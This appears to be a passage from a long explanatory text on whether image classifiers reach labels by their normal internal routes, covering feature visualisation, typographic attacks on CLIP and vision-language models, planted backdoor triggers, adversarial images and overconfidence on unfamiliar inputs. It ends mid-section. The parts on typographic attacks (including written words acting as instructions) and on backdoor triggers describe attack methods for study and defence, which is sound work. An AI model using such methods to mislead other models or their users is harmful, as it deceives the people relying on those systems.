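Suppose at some layer, pairs of cat photographs have an average correlation of 0.5, and pairs of a cat and an airplane have an average of 0.3. If a suspect image labelled "cat" has an average correlation of 0.32 with the cat photographs, its scaled similarity is (0.32 − 0.3)/(0.5 − 0.3), or 0.1. At that layer, the network's response to the image is barely closer to its response to cats than an unrelated image's would be. The score is unreliable when the two baselines, here 0.5 and 0.3, are nearly equal, because a small error in the correlations then changes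 the score a lot.

### Images computed to maximise a class

Geirhos and colleagues applied this check to feature visualisations, which are images computed to maximise a chosen unit's response. Google's dumbbells with arms were an early example. Geirhos's team computed an image for each class of InceptionV1 and compared it with photographs of that class.

In the first two thirds of the layers, the network's responses to photographs of a class and to the visualisation computed for that class were about as dissimilar as its responses to photographs of different classes. Its responses to a cat, for instance, were no more similar to those for the "cat" visualisation than to those for a flower or a pizza. The similarity between photographs and visualisations of the same class rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

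Some difference in the early layers would be harmless, since a computed image can have odd colours and textures and still show a cat. A difference in the middle layers is more of a problem because they contain units for parts of objects, such as paws, and a good picture of a cat should activate those units. Photographs of a class also tend to share a setting that the computed image lacks. This would keep its score below 1 even if the network processed the animal normally, but it seems unlikely to bring the score down to nearly 0.

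The arms in Google's dumbbell pictures may well have raised the dumbbell score, as Olah and colleagues' argument implies, but they could have done so through responses that arms in photographs seldom produce. Finding out whether an arm in a photograph also raises the score requires testing photographs, as Neuhaus and colleagues did with bird feeders.

### A unit with two unrelated behaviours

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that a network can treat computed images and photographs in entirely separate ways, by building a circuit of six units that does so. It begins with two units already in the network, F, which responds to feathers, and D, which responds to donuts. The researchers trained a third unit, E, to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for a computed image. This is an easy task, because the computation starts from noise and never produces anything that looks like a photograph. The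 other three units combine these outputs. With a large constant, say 100, their arrangement amounts to

B = max(0, D − 100E)

C = max(0, F − 100(1 − E))

A = B + C

On a photograph, E is 1, so B is pushed far below zero and outputs nothing, while C repeats F. On a computed image, E is 0, so C outputs nothing and B repeats D. Some invented values for D and F show the effect:

| Image | D | F | E | B | C | A |
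|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of feathers | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Photograph of a donut | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Computed image of a donut | 8 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

In photographs, unit A responds to feathers and not to donuts. But anyone who computes an image to maximise A's activation will get a donut, and might conclude that A detects donuts.

When the researchers gave every class in InceptionV1 such a circuit, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. The loss came from mistakes by E, which was right 99.49% of the time. The researchers could make each class display the picture of another class, or the Mona Lisa.

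A second construction needed no detector, because computed images usually produce much larger responses than photographs do. The researchers added units that stay at zero until the response is larger than any photograph produces. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet50 then had nearly the same visualisation, and the network's accuracy didn't change.

These circuits show that an image which maximises a unit need not reveal what the unit responds to in photographs, though nobody has suggested that ordinary training builds circuits like them. They also show why the comparison has to cover several layers. The feathers and the computed donut both give A a value of 8, and only the units before A show that the two values are unrelated.

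### Words written in the picture

A handwritten note can also change a label, and its cause is visible to people. The best-known case involves CLIP, which OpenAI trained on captioned pictures and which has no fixed list of classes. CLIP turns the picture and each candidate label into vectors (lists of numbers), then chooses the label whose vector is closest in direction to the picture's.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) credits Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, with first observing that the model was learning to read, and studies how written words can make it misclassify images. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reported that CLIP labelled an apple "iPod" when a note with that word was stuck to it, and that the word "pizza" made it label a dog as a pizza. Researchers call these typographic attacks.

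When the word "iPod" on a note causes a model to label an apple as an iPod, the word is a misattributed feature, because it doesn't change what the object is. It is probably not an unusual cause, though. Captions often repeat words that appear in a picture, such as the name on a box or a shop sign, so using those words helps a model match pictures to captions. The word and the object can therefore reach the same label by different routes, both of which the model uses regularly.

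Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, tested how far this affects other models. They photographed 1,162 scenes in which an object had a sticky note beside it with an unrelated word written by hand. For comparison, they made a copy of each picture in which the note was blank. Every model had to choose between the object and the written word, so guessing would give 50%. The table shows how often some of the models chose the object:

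| Model | Blank note | Handwritten word |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (OpenAI's ViT-L-14-336) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.4% | 84.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

CLIP chose the word about two thirds of the time. The LLaVA models use the same version of CLIP to turn pictures into numbers, which they pass to a language model. The LLaVA model with the larger language model did far better, so the numbers from CLIP must still contain a good deal of information about the object. The comparison with CLIP is less direct, because LLaVA answered a question about what the image depicted, while CLIP only matched the picture against the two labels.

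Models newer than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 may make fewer of these errors, but researchers were still studying the problem in 2026. *QuISE* (2026) reports that vision-language models tend to treat words in an image as evidence of what it shows, and notes that written words can also act as instructions. Telling a model what to look for may help. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) reports that an image encoder designed to take instructions became more robust when instructed to ignore text.

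Text that accompanies a picture, rather than appearing in it, also has mixed effects. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (2026) tested models on pictures of abnormal scenes, with and without a correct description. The description lowered GPT-5.1's accuracy from 26.3% to 17.8% but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 8.6% to 29.3%. Even recent models evidently differ a great deal in how they combine text with images.

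### Where CLIP picks up the word

The image encoders in these studies are mostly vision transformers. CLIP's encoder has one vector for the whole image, from which it computes the label, and one for each patch of the image. In every layer, attention heads move information among these vectors. A head gives each vector a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and passes on the weighted sum of their contents.

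In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for where a written word enters the global response. They added wrong class names to ImageNet pictures and fitted two linear probes at each layer, one to predict the object and one to predict the word. The object probe improved gradually across layers. The word probe did badly in the first half of the network, then improved sharply, exceeding 99% accuracy at the last layer.

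They then placed text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention weight fell on the patches with text. A few heads, all in the second half of the network, put noticeably more weight on those patches than the others did. The word probe began to improve quickly only after the layers that contained these heads.

Hufe and colleagues also intervened on these heads to test whether the label depended on them. A head that updates the global response can split its weight between that response and the patches. Moving weight away from the patches made the written word less likely to determine the label, and moving weight towards them had the opposite effect. Switching off selected heads, at most about a tenth of the total, raised accuracy on pictures with misleading words by up to 22 percentage points and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by less than one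 point.

This is better evidence of separate routes than a difference in responses would be. If the word and the object reached the label through the same heads, it would be hard to block one without much affecting the other.

Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, found heads of this kind by a different method. When they switched these heads off in the image encoders of several large vision-language models, the models answered questions about pictures containing distracting words substantially more accurately. So the heads that cause the errors in CLIP also appear to matter in models built on it.

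### Tracing the connections

Knowing which attention heads matter does not show how information travels between them. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) treats a vision transformer as a graph. Its nodes are the attention heads and the blocks of ordinary neurons, and each connection carries one node's output to a later node. A circuit is a set of connections that is enough to perform a particular task.

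To find the circuit for a label such as "zebra", the researchers took photographs of zebras and made copies in which software had replaced the animal with plausible background. They ran the network on both versions. Then, one connection at a time, they replaced the signal from the original with the signal from the copy. If the zebra logit hardly changed, they left the connection out of the circuit. Finally, they tested whether the network still labelled the pictures correctly when only the circuit carried signals from the originals. In a standard vision transformer, fewer than 10% of the connections were enough for nearly perfect accuracy.

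For written words they compared pictures with a word to the same pictures without it, so the circuit consisted of the connections that carried the word's effect. They averaged the differences in each component's responses between the two versions to get a direction, v, and then removed some of that direction when the network processed new pictures:

new response = response − α × max(0, c) × v

Here c measures how far the response extends along v, and α sets the strength of the correction. If c is negative, nothing changes. The researchers call this steering. The table shows how often the written word determined the label in CLIP, and how accurate the model was on pictures without added words:

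| Placement of the word | Attack success, before → after | Accuracy without words, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| One large text | 39.1% → 2.8% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Many small texts | 39.4% → 1.6% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Along the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

Żukowska and colleagues reported results at the steering strength that cut successful attacks by 90%, so the size of the reduction was partly their choice. The accompanying drop in performance, which was small in the first two cases and about seven percentage points in the third, is more informative. Steering the same number of connections outside the circuit did not have the same effect, which is good evidence that the method had found connections specific to the word.

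The averages cover 13 words that were selected because they worked. Success varied widely between words. In large letters, "orange" changed the label 56.5% of the time and "projectile" 0.0% of the time. With a large word in the picture, steering raised accuracy from 34.7% to 50.0%, still below the 55.8% for pictures without words.

Changes in the early layers alone were enough to reduce the attacks, although Hufe and colleagues had found the important heads in the second half of the network. The two results are compatible because the word has to be present in the responses of the patches that contain it before any head can copy it to the global response, and steering can remove it from those patch responses.

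### Planted triggers

CLIP's sensitivity to words came from its ordinary training, whereas a planted trigger is added deliberately. Someone trains the model to give a chosen label whenever a certain pattern appears, and the pattern can be unrelated to the label.

A tampered model can be as accurate as a normal one on ordinary pictures because they don't contain the trigger. In the toy airplane classifier, w is 1 when an airplane is present, p is 1 when the patch is present, and the patch switches off the airplane response r = w(1 − p). The score is s = 6r + 6p − 2. When p is 0, this reduces to s = 6w − 2, the score of an untampered classifier, so testing on clean pictures can't distinguish the two, however many are used. The added part of the model is idle on those pictures, much as unit B in the circuit of Geirhos and colleagues is idle on photographs.

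In a real network, the trigger has to share units with everything else the model has learned, so the fit may be less exact. But large networks have enough spare capacity to respond to one more pattern without losing much accuracy on the rest.

In practice, a trigger differs from a shortcut mainly in that it may never turn up until the person who knows about it uses it. A shortcut such as a bird feeder turns up in ordinary photographs, so a large enough collection of them will include some feeders without hummingbirds.

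The toy classifier gives an airplane without the patch and a truck with it the same score, 4, and therefore the same confidence. The responses before the score are different:

| Picture | r | p | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Truck with the patch | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Comparing the earlier layer would reveal the different route here, and also for an airplane with the patch, where r is 0 and p is 1 although the label is correct.

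### Maps of perturbed images

Researchers began to map the routes of perturbed images several years before the work on vision transformers. In 2018, Wang, Su and colleagues, in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, attached an adjustable gate to every channel of a convolutional network. A channel is a set of units that apply the same weights at different places in the picture. The gate multiplies the channel's output by a number, which can be zero. For each image, the researchers adjusted the gates to minimise

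difference from the network's original probabilities + 0.05 × sum of the gates

The first part keeps the network's answer the same, whether right or wrong, and the second closes every gate that isn't needed. In the VGG-16 network, about 13.5% of the channels stayed open on average. Closing the most important 1% of these, or 0.13% of all channels, lowered accuracy by nearly 34 percentage points, so the open gates marked channels that mattered.

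Wang and colleagues then compared the gates for a perturbed image with those for the original and for ordinary images of the target class. When they perturbed a tabby cat into a "car wheel", the gates matched the original cat's in the early layers, diverged from them in the middle layers, and matched those of real car wheels in the late layers. The perturbed image joined the normal route of its new class only towards the end of the network, much as computed images did.

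A program trained on the gates could tell perturbed images from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.88 to 0.92, depending on the type of program and the number of examples. The conditions were favourable, because the attack was the same in training and testing, and the target classes were random, so most were quite unlike the original. When the researchers perturbed a tabby cat into a "tiger cat", the routes hardly diverged, because the two classes' routes already overlapped. *Adversarial Defense Through Network Profiling Based Path Extraction* (2019) added that adjusting the gates takes a long time for each image, and that their large number makes it harder to generalise to other attacks.

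Gates show where the routes diverge but not what the channels respond to. *Bluff* (Das, Park and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that also displays these features. For each layer of InceptionV1, the tool selects the neurons that typically respond most strongly to the original class, the target class or the perturbed images. It then shows which of them respond strongly only to the perturbed images.

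Das and colleagues give the example of images of a diamondback, a venomous snake, that an attack caused the network to label "vine snake". Vine snakes are green, and neurons for green leaves and green bumps normally contribute to the label. The perturbed images also activated neurons that respond to blue things such as blue birds, and these fed into the usual vine snake neurons. They describe the blue neurons as an alternative route that bypasses the usual one. In another example, an attack changed a panda's label to "armadillo" through a neuron for brown birds, which are small and round like armadillos, and then neurons for scales and bumps.

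In the snake example, a weak attack used more of these alternative neurons than a strong one did. This is what one might expect if small perturbations work by interference, but one pair of classes is weak evidence. Das and colleagues didn't switch off the blue neurons to see whether the label changed back. They suggest blocking such routes as a possible defence, but until someone tries this on these images, the blue neurons could be a side effect of the attack.

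*Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) surveys work by other researchers who have adapted Wang and colleagues' method to planted triggers.

### What a difference in responses can prove

Two images can produce similar responses by different routes through the network. Geirhos and colleagues found that responses to computed images and photographs become more similar in the last third of the network, but they note that this doesn't mean the same earlier units produced those responses. Some increase is inevitable because an image that strongly activates the "cat" logit has to resemble cats in whatever the logit depends on. They therefore treat similarity as a necessary condition for shared processing. If the responses differ, the computed image has probably been processed differently from the photographs, but it could still have taken another route even if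 they are similar.

A low similarity score doesn't necessarily mean that an input reached its label by another route, because a layer's responses include much that has no effect on the label. *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes a picture of a sheepdog for which the most active neuron responded to a ball. A picture of a sheepdog without a ball would lack that response but could still reach the same label by the same route. Likewise, a dumbbell on the Moon might score low only because nearly everything around it is unfamiliar.

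Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by closing the gates of channels that the label doesn't need. But their gates can also mislead when either of two channels would be enough, because the second part of the formula favours closing one of them, and the result may not show which one the label depended on in the full network.

A more direct test is to intervene on the route itself. Suppose someone suspects that the label "iPod" came from a real iPod in the picture and not from the word beside it. They could replace the signals that normally carry information about the object with those from a picture without an iPod. If the label remains, something else was enough to produce it. If it also remains when they restore the object's signals and block the word's, either route was enough on its own, so the label was overdetermined.

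### Whether there is a normal route

All of these comparisons assume that a class has a normal route through the network, which a suspect image may not follow. Żukowska and colleagues found that this is only roughly true. When they searched for a class's circuit several times with different sets of photographs, they got different circuits.

They measured the overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of connections that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The values were between 0.6 and 0.8, so two circuits of equal size would share between three quarters and about nine tenths of their connections. For example, if each circuit has 100 connections and they share 75, then 125 connections appear in at least one, and the similarity is 75/125, or 0.6.

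Żukowska and colleagues take the remaining differences as a sign of real redundancy, with several overlapping circuits each able to produce the label. They suggest thinking of each class as having a distribution of plausible circuits rather than a single one. This fits the peacock example, in which either the head or the tail alone was enough for the label.

The search method may cause some of the variation. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, argue that existing methods overfit to the example pictures, so swapping a few for equally good ones can change the circuit unpredictably. To correct for this, they run the search many times, each time with some pictures deleted at random. They keep a component if nearly all the searches include it, reject it if nearly all leave it out, and otherwise make no decision.

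They also proved how many changes to the set of pictures the resulting decisions can withstand. If p is the chance of deleting each picture and τ is the share of searches that must agree, the number is

log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down.

With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, this gives 5, so adding, removing or replacing up to five pictures would not change any of the decisions. There is a small chance of error because the shares are estimates. In the circuit for "African crocodile", this procedure kept neurons for teeth and removed a neuron for birds. Across several collections of unfamiliar pictures, the stable circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and had up to 41% fewer neurons. At least some of the variation therefore seems to come from the choice of pictures, because discarding the unstable parts should have made the circuits worse if all the variation reflected genuine alternatives.

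A network can also use different parts of what it has learned about a class for different pictures of that class. In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) distinguish a global circuit, which describes how features generally influence one another, from an instance circuit, which contains only what mattered for one picture. They computed the global circuit from the learned weights and how often features were active together. Removing the ten most important features in a class's global circuit lowered CLIP's average accuracy on 50 classes from 60% to 22%, while removing random features did no harm. The global circuit therefore includes features that the labels depend on, though the network need not use the whole circuit for any single picture.

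To allow for this variety, a comparison can test whether a suspect image is further from the ordinary images of its class than they are from one another. Geirhos and colleagues' scale does this on average, since a score of 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the class, not a perfect match. Żukowska and colleagues found that circuits for the same class resembled each other clearly more than they resembled circuits for other classes. The margin is smaller between related classes. The circuits for two breeds of corgi shared many more connections than those for a corgi and a revolver, which may be why the route from "tabby cat" to "tiger cat" was so hard to tell from a normal one.

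The choice of comparison pictures also determines what counts as normal. Żukowska and colleagues painted out the object and kept the background, so their circuits leave out connections that carry only the background's influence. If the network recognised a cow by the grass, its route to the label would differ from such a circuit, even if the network recognises most cows that way. These circuits are therefore closer to the intended cause of a label than to its usual cause. The layer-by-layer check uses ordinary photographs, so its normal route for "cow" would include the grass, and a picture labelled "cow" because of grass alone could look less unusual.

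## Confident labels for images unlike the training data

A classifier that can output only animal labels will assign one to a picture of an empty meadow, even though none is right. *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) describes this as closed set recognition, which works only if every picture shows one of the listed classes. Rejecting low-confidence predictions helped somewhat in that work, but meaningless images could still pass the confidence check.

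A classifier with 1,000 classes could give each of them a confidence of 0.001, so having to choose a class doesn't explain high confidence. Confidence can be high partly because it depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose a classifier has two classes, and a clear photograph of a cow gets logits of 12 for "cow" and 6 for "sheep". If a photograph of an empty meadow gets 4 and −2, the confidence in "cow" is 0.998 for both images. High confidence means that the evidence favours one class over the others, and grass alone may be enough to favour "cow".

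### Moving away from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the confidence of ReLU networks, a common family, approaches 1 as an input moves away from the data in almost any direction. A neuron in these networks outputs zero when its weighted sum is negative. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network only multiplies and adds, so every logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant.

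Each combination of active and inactive neurons has its own region in the space of possible images. There are finitely many regions, and each is convex, so a straight line never returns to a region it has left. Multiplying all of a picture's pixel values by a growing number t moves the picture along a straight line, which must eventually enter a region and stay there. From then on, each logit changes at a fixed rate, and the gap between the logit with the highest rate and the others grows without limit, unless there is an exact tie for the highest rate.

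Suppose that in the last region the logits are 2t + 1 for "cow" and t + 5 for "sheep":

| t | Logit for "cow" | Logit for "sheep" | Label | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 6 | sheep | 0.95 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | tie | 0.50 |
| 10 | 21 | 15 | cow | 0.998 |
| 20 | 41 | 25 | cow | 0.9999999 |

The constants favour "sheep", but they stop mattering as t grows. The picture at t = 20 contains nothing that it lacked at t = 1. The rates come from weights fitted to ordinary pictures, and no training picture was this far from ordinary.

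Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to make confidences less extreme, only means that t has to be larger. A radial basis function network can avoid the problem because its score for each class is a sum of bumps centred on the training pictures. Far from all of them, every bump fades to zero and each of K classes gets a confidence near 1/K. The theorem doesn't cover vision transformers, because their attention heads use a softmax, which is not piecewise linear.

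### Unrecognisable images with ordinary pixel values

Hein and colleagues accept that their theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum and t can't grow without limit. They therefore multiplied the pixel values of random noise images by t, raising t until a network was 99.9% confident in some class, and then lowered any value above the maximum to that maximum. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the median t was 8.1, so this last step would have set about seven eighths of the values to the maximum, leaving a nearly white image with darker specks. The network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of these images, and the share was at least 98.7% for networks trained on three other datasets.

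In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) found meaningless images, with pixel values in the permitted range, that classifiers labelled with high confidence. Their evolutionary algorithm changed images at random and kept whichever version got the highest confidence for each class. A small network trained on handwritten digits soon labelled images that look like static as digits with 99.99% confidence. AlexNet, a network trained on ImageNet, was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds the median confidence was 21.59%, although images for 45 of the 1,000 classes reached at least 99%.

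The search did much better with images built from smooth, repeating patterns. After 5,000 rounds, the classifier's median confidence was 88.11%, about the same as for real photographs. People would not have recognised most of these images, but many contained something connected with the label. The "baseball" had red stitching on white, and the "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water. When the researchers removed some copies of a repeated element, the confidence often fell a little, so the extra copies had been adding to it.

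Nguyen and colleagues attribute the result to how classifiers learn. Training teaches a classifier to separate starfish from the other classes on its list without requiring it to learn what a starfish looks like. The region it labels as starfish can therefore be far larger than the part that photographs of starfish occupy, and an image deep inside that region gets high confidence even if it looks nothing like them. A second network with the same design but different starting weights gave about 64% of the images the same label as the first, but both networks gave at least 99% confidence to only about 6%.

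"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" tested adding a class for unrecognisable images evolved to get confident labels, then retraining. This lowered an ImageNet network's median confidence on newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%, but 15 rounds of retraining made no difference for digits. The ImageNet network may have learned to recognise the style of the images, since it also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures made with the same software in the new class.

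Hein and colleagues tried a similar remedy, training networks to have low confidence on noise, including noise altered to raise the confidence. The table shows the average confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10:

| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Noise | 0.83 | 0.10 |
| House numbers | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| Classrooms | 0.74 | 0.75 |
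| Objects from CIFAR-100 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The remedy worked completely on noise and fairly well on house numbers, but it did not help with photographs of classrooms or of other objects. Confidence in meaningless patterns and confidence in photographs of things the classifier has no label for seem to be largely separate problems.

### Why confidence often falls instead

Nguyen's team searched for images that would get high-confidence labels, so their results don't tell us what happens with a typical unfamiliar picture. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found across eight datasets that as inputs become less like the training data, outputs usually drift towards the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess is the frequency of each class in training, so each of ten equally common classes would get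 a probability of 0.1.

The weights of a trained layer mostly pick up a limited set of directions, and responses to training pictures lie along the same directions. Responses to unfamiliar pictures lie partly outside them, so less of the response gets through each layer. By the last layers, most of what is left comes from the constants that each layer adds. In the networks that Kang and colleagues examined, these constants alone produced outputs close to the class frequencies.

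This is compatible with the theorem about ReLU networks, because multiplying an image's pixel values by a growing number makes the network's responses larger, while rotating a digit or adding noise to a photograph tends to make them smaller. Most of the images in this study showed known classes in altered form, such as sketches of ImageNet objects, so it provides less evidence about new objects. Adversarial images were an exception to the pattern, which is expected because they are computed to produce a strong response.

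### The familiarity hypothesis

Image classifiers tend to produce a lower top logit for objects outside their training classes. Dietterich and Guyer (2022) argue in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that this happens mainly because familiar features are absent, not because the network detects new ones. Training produces features that help tell the known classes apart, and a new object activates fewer of them.

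In a network trained on six of the CIFAR-10 classes, pictures of those classes activated about ten features above a strength of 1, while pictures of the other four classes activated about six. To check that the missing features belonged to the object, Dietterich and Guyer trained another network on eight classes, including dogs and trains. They blurred the object in each test photograph, left the background sharp, and noted which features weakened. They then tested the network on pictures of seven new classes, including cats and buses. In the picture with the lowest top logit, the features that normally respond to the object and support the label contributed 6.2 less to that logit than their average for the class, while all other features affected by the blurring contributed only 1.3 less.

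The hypothesis also predicts that hiding part of a known object should make it look new. Known objects had a higher top logit than new ones 67% of the time, and blurring the known objects reduced this to 54%, close to guessing. More varied training should also help separate known objects from new ones, because it produces more specific features. Adding 80 classes to a network trained on ten raised the same measure from 76% to 89%.

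Some new objects activate the features that normally support a known label. These features were more active than average in the images of new classes with the highest top logits. New classes that closely resemble known ones tend to get a known label with high confidence, which *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the "familiarity trap".

A familiar setting could also lead to a confident label for a new object. Dietterich and Guyer point out that when a new object appears beside a known one, the known object activates its usual features and the new one goes unnoticed. The same should hold for anything else the classifier counts as evidence. Suppose the toy dumbbell classifier, with s = 3m + 3a − 2, receives a picture of a flexed arm holding a jug. It has no feature for jugs, so its confidence in "dumbbell" is 0.73, the same as for a bare arm. With s = 6a − 2, its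 confidence is 0.98. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) proposes adding a separate score for new features, which the classifier would need to react to the jug itself.

### Water without a bird

In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li tested how networks respond to an object's usual background when the object is absent. They trained networks on Waterbirds, varying how often the background matched the type of bird, and then showed the networks photographs of water and land with no birds.

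To judge whether the networks treated these scenes like birds, they used a score computed from the logits, which is usually close to the largest logit. They set a cut-off that 95% of ordinary bird pictures passed and counted how many of the empty scenes passed too. For comparison, they did the same with unrelated images, such as house numbers and indoor scenes:

| Training birds on their usual background | Empty scenes that passed | Unrelated images that passed |
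|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59.9% | 19.2% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 37.4% |
| 90% | 74.4% | 51.3% |

Using the confidence itself gave almost the same result for empty scenes at 70%, with 74.7% passing. Accuracy on ordinary bird pictures stayed between 94% and 97%, so it was little use as a warning.

The effect of the correlation is less certain than it looks in the table. Results for the empty scenes typically varied by 12 or 13 percentage points between training runs, with only four runs at each level. The correlation also can't explain the 50% row, where the background carried no information about the bird but most of the empty scenes still passed.

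Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in the longer 2021 version of the paper. The classes were the digits 0 and 1 on coloured backgrounds, and the test images showed other digits on the same colours. As the share of training digits on their usual colours rose from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of test images that passed rose from 5.4% to 13.5% to 30.5%.

The labels also suggest that the bird networks relied on the background. On average, the networks labelled 93.9% of the empty water scenes "waterbird" and 80.7% of the empty land scenes "landbird". In a third task, Ming and colleagues trained networks to recognise grey hair in portraits where 82.9% of the grey-haired people were men. The networks labelled 86.5% of bald men "grey hair". Ming and colleagues attribute this to gender, but bald men are often older, so wrinkles or a grey beard could have contributed.

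They also give a mathematical model of how a background can produce any level of confidence. Let u be the strength of the background feature and β a positive constant that reflects how well it predicts the class. If the two classes are equally common and the picture contains nothing that bears on either of them, then

confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−2βu)).

With β = 1, a background of strength 1 gives a confidence of 0.88, and one of strength 2 gives 0.98. Strengthening the background further brings the confidence arbitrarily close to 1, as moving further in one direction does in the theorem about ReLU networks. The model shows that such pictures can exist, but it doesn't show that they are common.

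Five training methods designed to find rules that hold in every setting barely helped. With the best one, 70.8% of empty scenes passed, down from 74.2%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues found an even more extreme result on UrbanCars, where cars usually appear in matching surroundings (*Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2025). The networks were more confident about a picture with a car than a picture without one in only 38.5% of comparisons. Guessing would give 50%, so the networks tended to be more confident when there was no car.

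A classifier that relies heavily on the background can confidently label an image with no bird in it. Suppose b is 1 for a waterbird, −1 for a landbird and 0 for no bird, and g is 1 for a water background and −1 for land. If the score for "waterbird" is s = b + 3g and the confidence is the sigmoid of s, a waterbird on water gets a confidence of 0.98, empty water gets 0.95, and a landbird on water gets 0.88. Empty water gets a higher confidence than a landbird on water because the landbird lowers the score.

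The problem was milder with more classes. The corresponding figure was 83.1% for a classifier with 100 classes on the photographs Neuhaus and colleagues collected, such as those of bird feeders without hummingbirds. Zohrabi and colleagues also found that the internal responses could show that the bird was missing much better than the confidence did, but they helped little with the bald men.

### Three meanings of "out-of-distribution"

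Researchers use "out-of-distribution" for a picture of a new class, for a known class in a new setting, and for a picture with no object at all. The term describes the picture and leaves open what caused the label. The table gives examples, some of which assume a short list of labels:

| Picture | Label | Cause | Unusual? | Unintended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New class: a boat on a lake | waterbird | Water | No | Yes |
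| New class: a wolf | dog | Fur and muzzle | No | Yes |
| Known class, new setting: a cow on a beach | cow | The cow | No | No |
| Known class, new setting: a cow on a beach | camel | Sand | No | Yes |
| No object: an empty lake | waterbird | Water | No | Yes |
| No object: an evolved pattern | starfish | Computed shapes and colours | Yes | Yes |

When an image shows a class absent from the training data, the cause of the label is always unintended, because the object the label names isn't there. Still, the same cause usually produces that label on ordinary images. A classifier that labels a wolf as a dog is responding to fur and a muzzle, which really are parts of a dog, so these features aren't misattributed as they are in the boat example. The classifier errs because it lacks the finer features that would rule out a wolf.

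A classifier may label a known class in a new setting without relying on a wrong cause. Spawrious, a dataset of dog breeds, tests whether a classifier relies on the background by changing which background goes with which breed between training and testing. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) uses it to study a training method that separates each object from its background. For bird pictures, the method needed 287 hand-labelled examples, which took one person a little over four hours to label.

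Confusing new classes with new settings can make a safeguard react to the wrong thing. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) describes a picture that three modern detection methods rated as more normal than 99% of pictures of new classes. After a modest change to the picture's appearance, they rated it as more normal than only 61% to 84% of them, although the object and the classifier's label were the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes a related objection to treating uncertainty as a sign that a picture is out-of-distribution, because a classifier can be unsure about a known object or sure about a new one.

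When a picture doesn't contain the object a classifier names, the cause of the label can be ordinary or unusual. Water is among the most common causes of the label "waterbird", so a classifier may give an empty lake that label for much the same reason it did many training pictures. It labels an evolved pattern "starfish" because of a combination of shapes and colours that no photograph contains, though the blue of the water may contribute, as it does in photographs of real starfish.

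## Whether the output alone can reveal a wrong cause

A classifier can label a photograph of an empty lake "waterbird" with about as much confidence as a photograph of a duck. One response is to add a detector, a second program that decides whether to trust each label. The simplest detectors receive only the classifier's output, meaning its logits and the probabilities computed from them. Outsiders often have only the probabilities, because many companies return them to customers but keep the network private.

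### An argument from equal outputs

A short argument shows that such a detector can't be perfect:

1. If two pictures produce the same output, a detector that receives only the output must treat them alike.
2. Some pairs of pictures produce the same output and the same label, although the label has its intended cause in one picture and a wrong cause in the other.
3. For any such pair, the detector must either accept the label with the wrong cause or reject the label with the right one.

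A detector could still catch every wrong cause by rejecting every label. The argument rules out catching them all without false alarms.

The first premise follows from what "only the output" means. Even a randomized detector would reject both pictures with the same probability. The second premise holds for the toy dumbbell classifier, which gives the same score to a dumbbell on the floor and a bare arm. Whether it holds for real classifiers depends on how much information their outputs leave out.

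Counting suggests that a classifier's logits leave out much of the information in a picture. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. At 8 bits each, that comes to about 1.2 million bits, while 1,000 logits of 32 bits each hold only 32,000. There are far more possible pictures than possible outputs, so enormous numbers of pictures must share an output. But most possible pictures look like static, and counting alone doesn't show that recognisable pictures of different things ever share an output.

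### Different pictures with the same logits

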